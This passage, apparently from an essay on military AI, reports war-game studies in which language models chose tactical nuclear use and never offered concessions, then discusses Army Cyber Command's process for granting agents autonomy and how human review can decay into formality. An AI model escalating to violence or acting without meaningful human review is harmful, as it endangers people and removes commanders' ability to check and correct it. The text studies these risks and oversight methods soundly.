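Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play rival national leaders in 21 games, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but in 329 turns none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

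Three times, a model's move led to all-out nuclear war. In two of those cases, the model had chosen a less severe action, but a rule that simulated accidents escalated it. A commander who limits a counterattack's effect should likewise allow for a strike that has a greater effect than planned.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Benjamin Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and gave each model every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. All five of a model's answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included extra sentences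 that described a threat to the State's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike.

Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same final decision after the same nine rounds of escalation. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

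Nuclear war games differ greatly from disabling a server, and developers have since released newer models. But the general's system also received its order in words, and the order described an urgent threat. If reviewers had tested that order only once, they might have seen a restrained response that the system would not repeat. Reviewers should run the same case many times, with and without a deadline, before a commander signs the order.

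### How Army Cyber Command decides

Army Cyber Command already has a procedure for deciding what its agents may do alone. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people under a lieutenant colonel, to build and train the agents. DefenseScoop reported in August that the command was using 17 "agentic mission elements" and that agents were searching the Pentagon's network for intruders every day.

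Each agent has a work role, such as data engineer or host analyst, and a job qualification record like a soldier's. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), the agent trains for the role and then works on a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, it goes back for retraining. Eubank and his staff meet daily to set limits, and ask whether a human or an agent should answer for a given risk.

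A governance board then decides whether an agent may go on performing a task without human intervention, Riley Ceder reported for *Military Times* in October. The attraction of removing the human is speed. Eubank said that an agent had done in two days what would take an analytics support officer six months.

The responses the agents may eventually carry out are still undecided, even on the Army's own part of the network. Eubank said the question would be whether people are "ready to let the agent actually take action", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He wants to loosen the limits step by step.

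Deciding task by task, based on past work, is a sound method for routine jobs. An agent that sorts alerts makes thousands of choices that people can check, so the board soon learns how often it is wrong. Strikes abroad are rarer, and the board may never learn of the harm they do.

Eubank's assurance that people still check all the agents' work should also be read with caution. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that every machine team checks in with its human team daily. That may be enough for an agent that analyses data, but in the invented case the check could have come hours after both strikes.

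### Whether review becomes a formality

Critics doubt that any of these procedures would work in a real attack. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that people can keep the formal power to decide while the pace of operations leaves them no time to think. By the time they decide, the software has selected the information they see, and so has partly made the decision.

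The Cipher Brief argues that there is little point in using the machine if a reviewer has to repeat its work, and little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. The article accepts that reviewers still catch real errors in some kinds of work, but says militaries should be honest about where reviewers do not.

A person who must approve everything does face the dilemma, but a reviewer can also check things the machine did not. The general's system had attributed the attack to a server, but nobody had asked who else depended on that server or whether isolation would be enough. An officer could have asked both questions without repeating the attribution.

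Reviewers can also spend more time on each decision if they have fewer to make. Suppose a military faces 1,000 alerts in a night and examining each one properly takes 20 minutes. Examining them all would take 333 hours, so reviewers would soon be approving without reading. If software handles the alerts by isolating machines, and only six lead to a proposed strike abroad, one officer can examine those six in two hours.

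A military can test whether such reviews are real by planting errors in some of the strikes it sends for approval. If an officer has approved 200 strikes and refused none, the system may be excellent or the officer may have stopped checking, and the planted errors would show which. The officer must also be free to take the 20 minutes a review needs, so superiors have to accept that some attackers will escape in the meantime.

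Some strikes will leave no time for a genuine decision. For those, the commander has to choose the targets and limit the effects beforehand, and answer for that choice.
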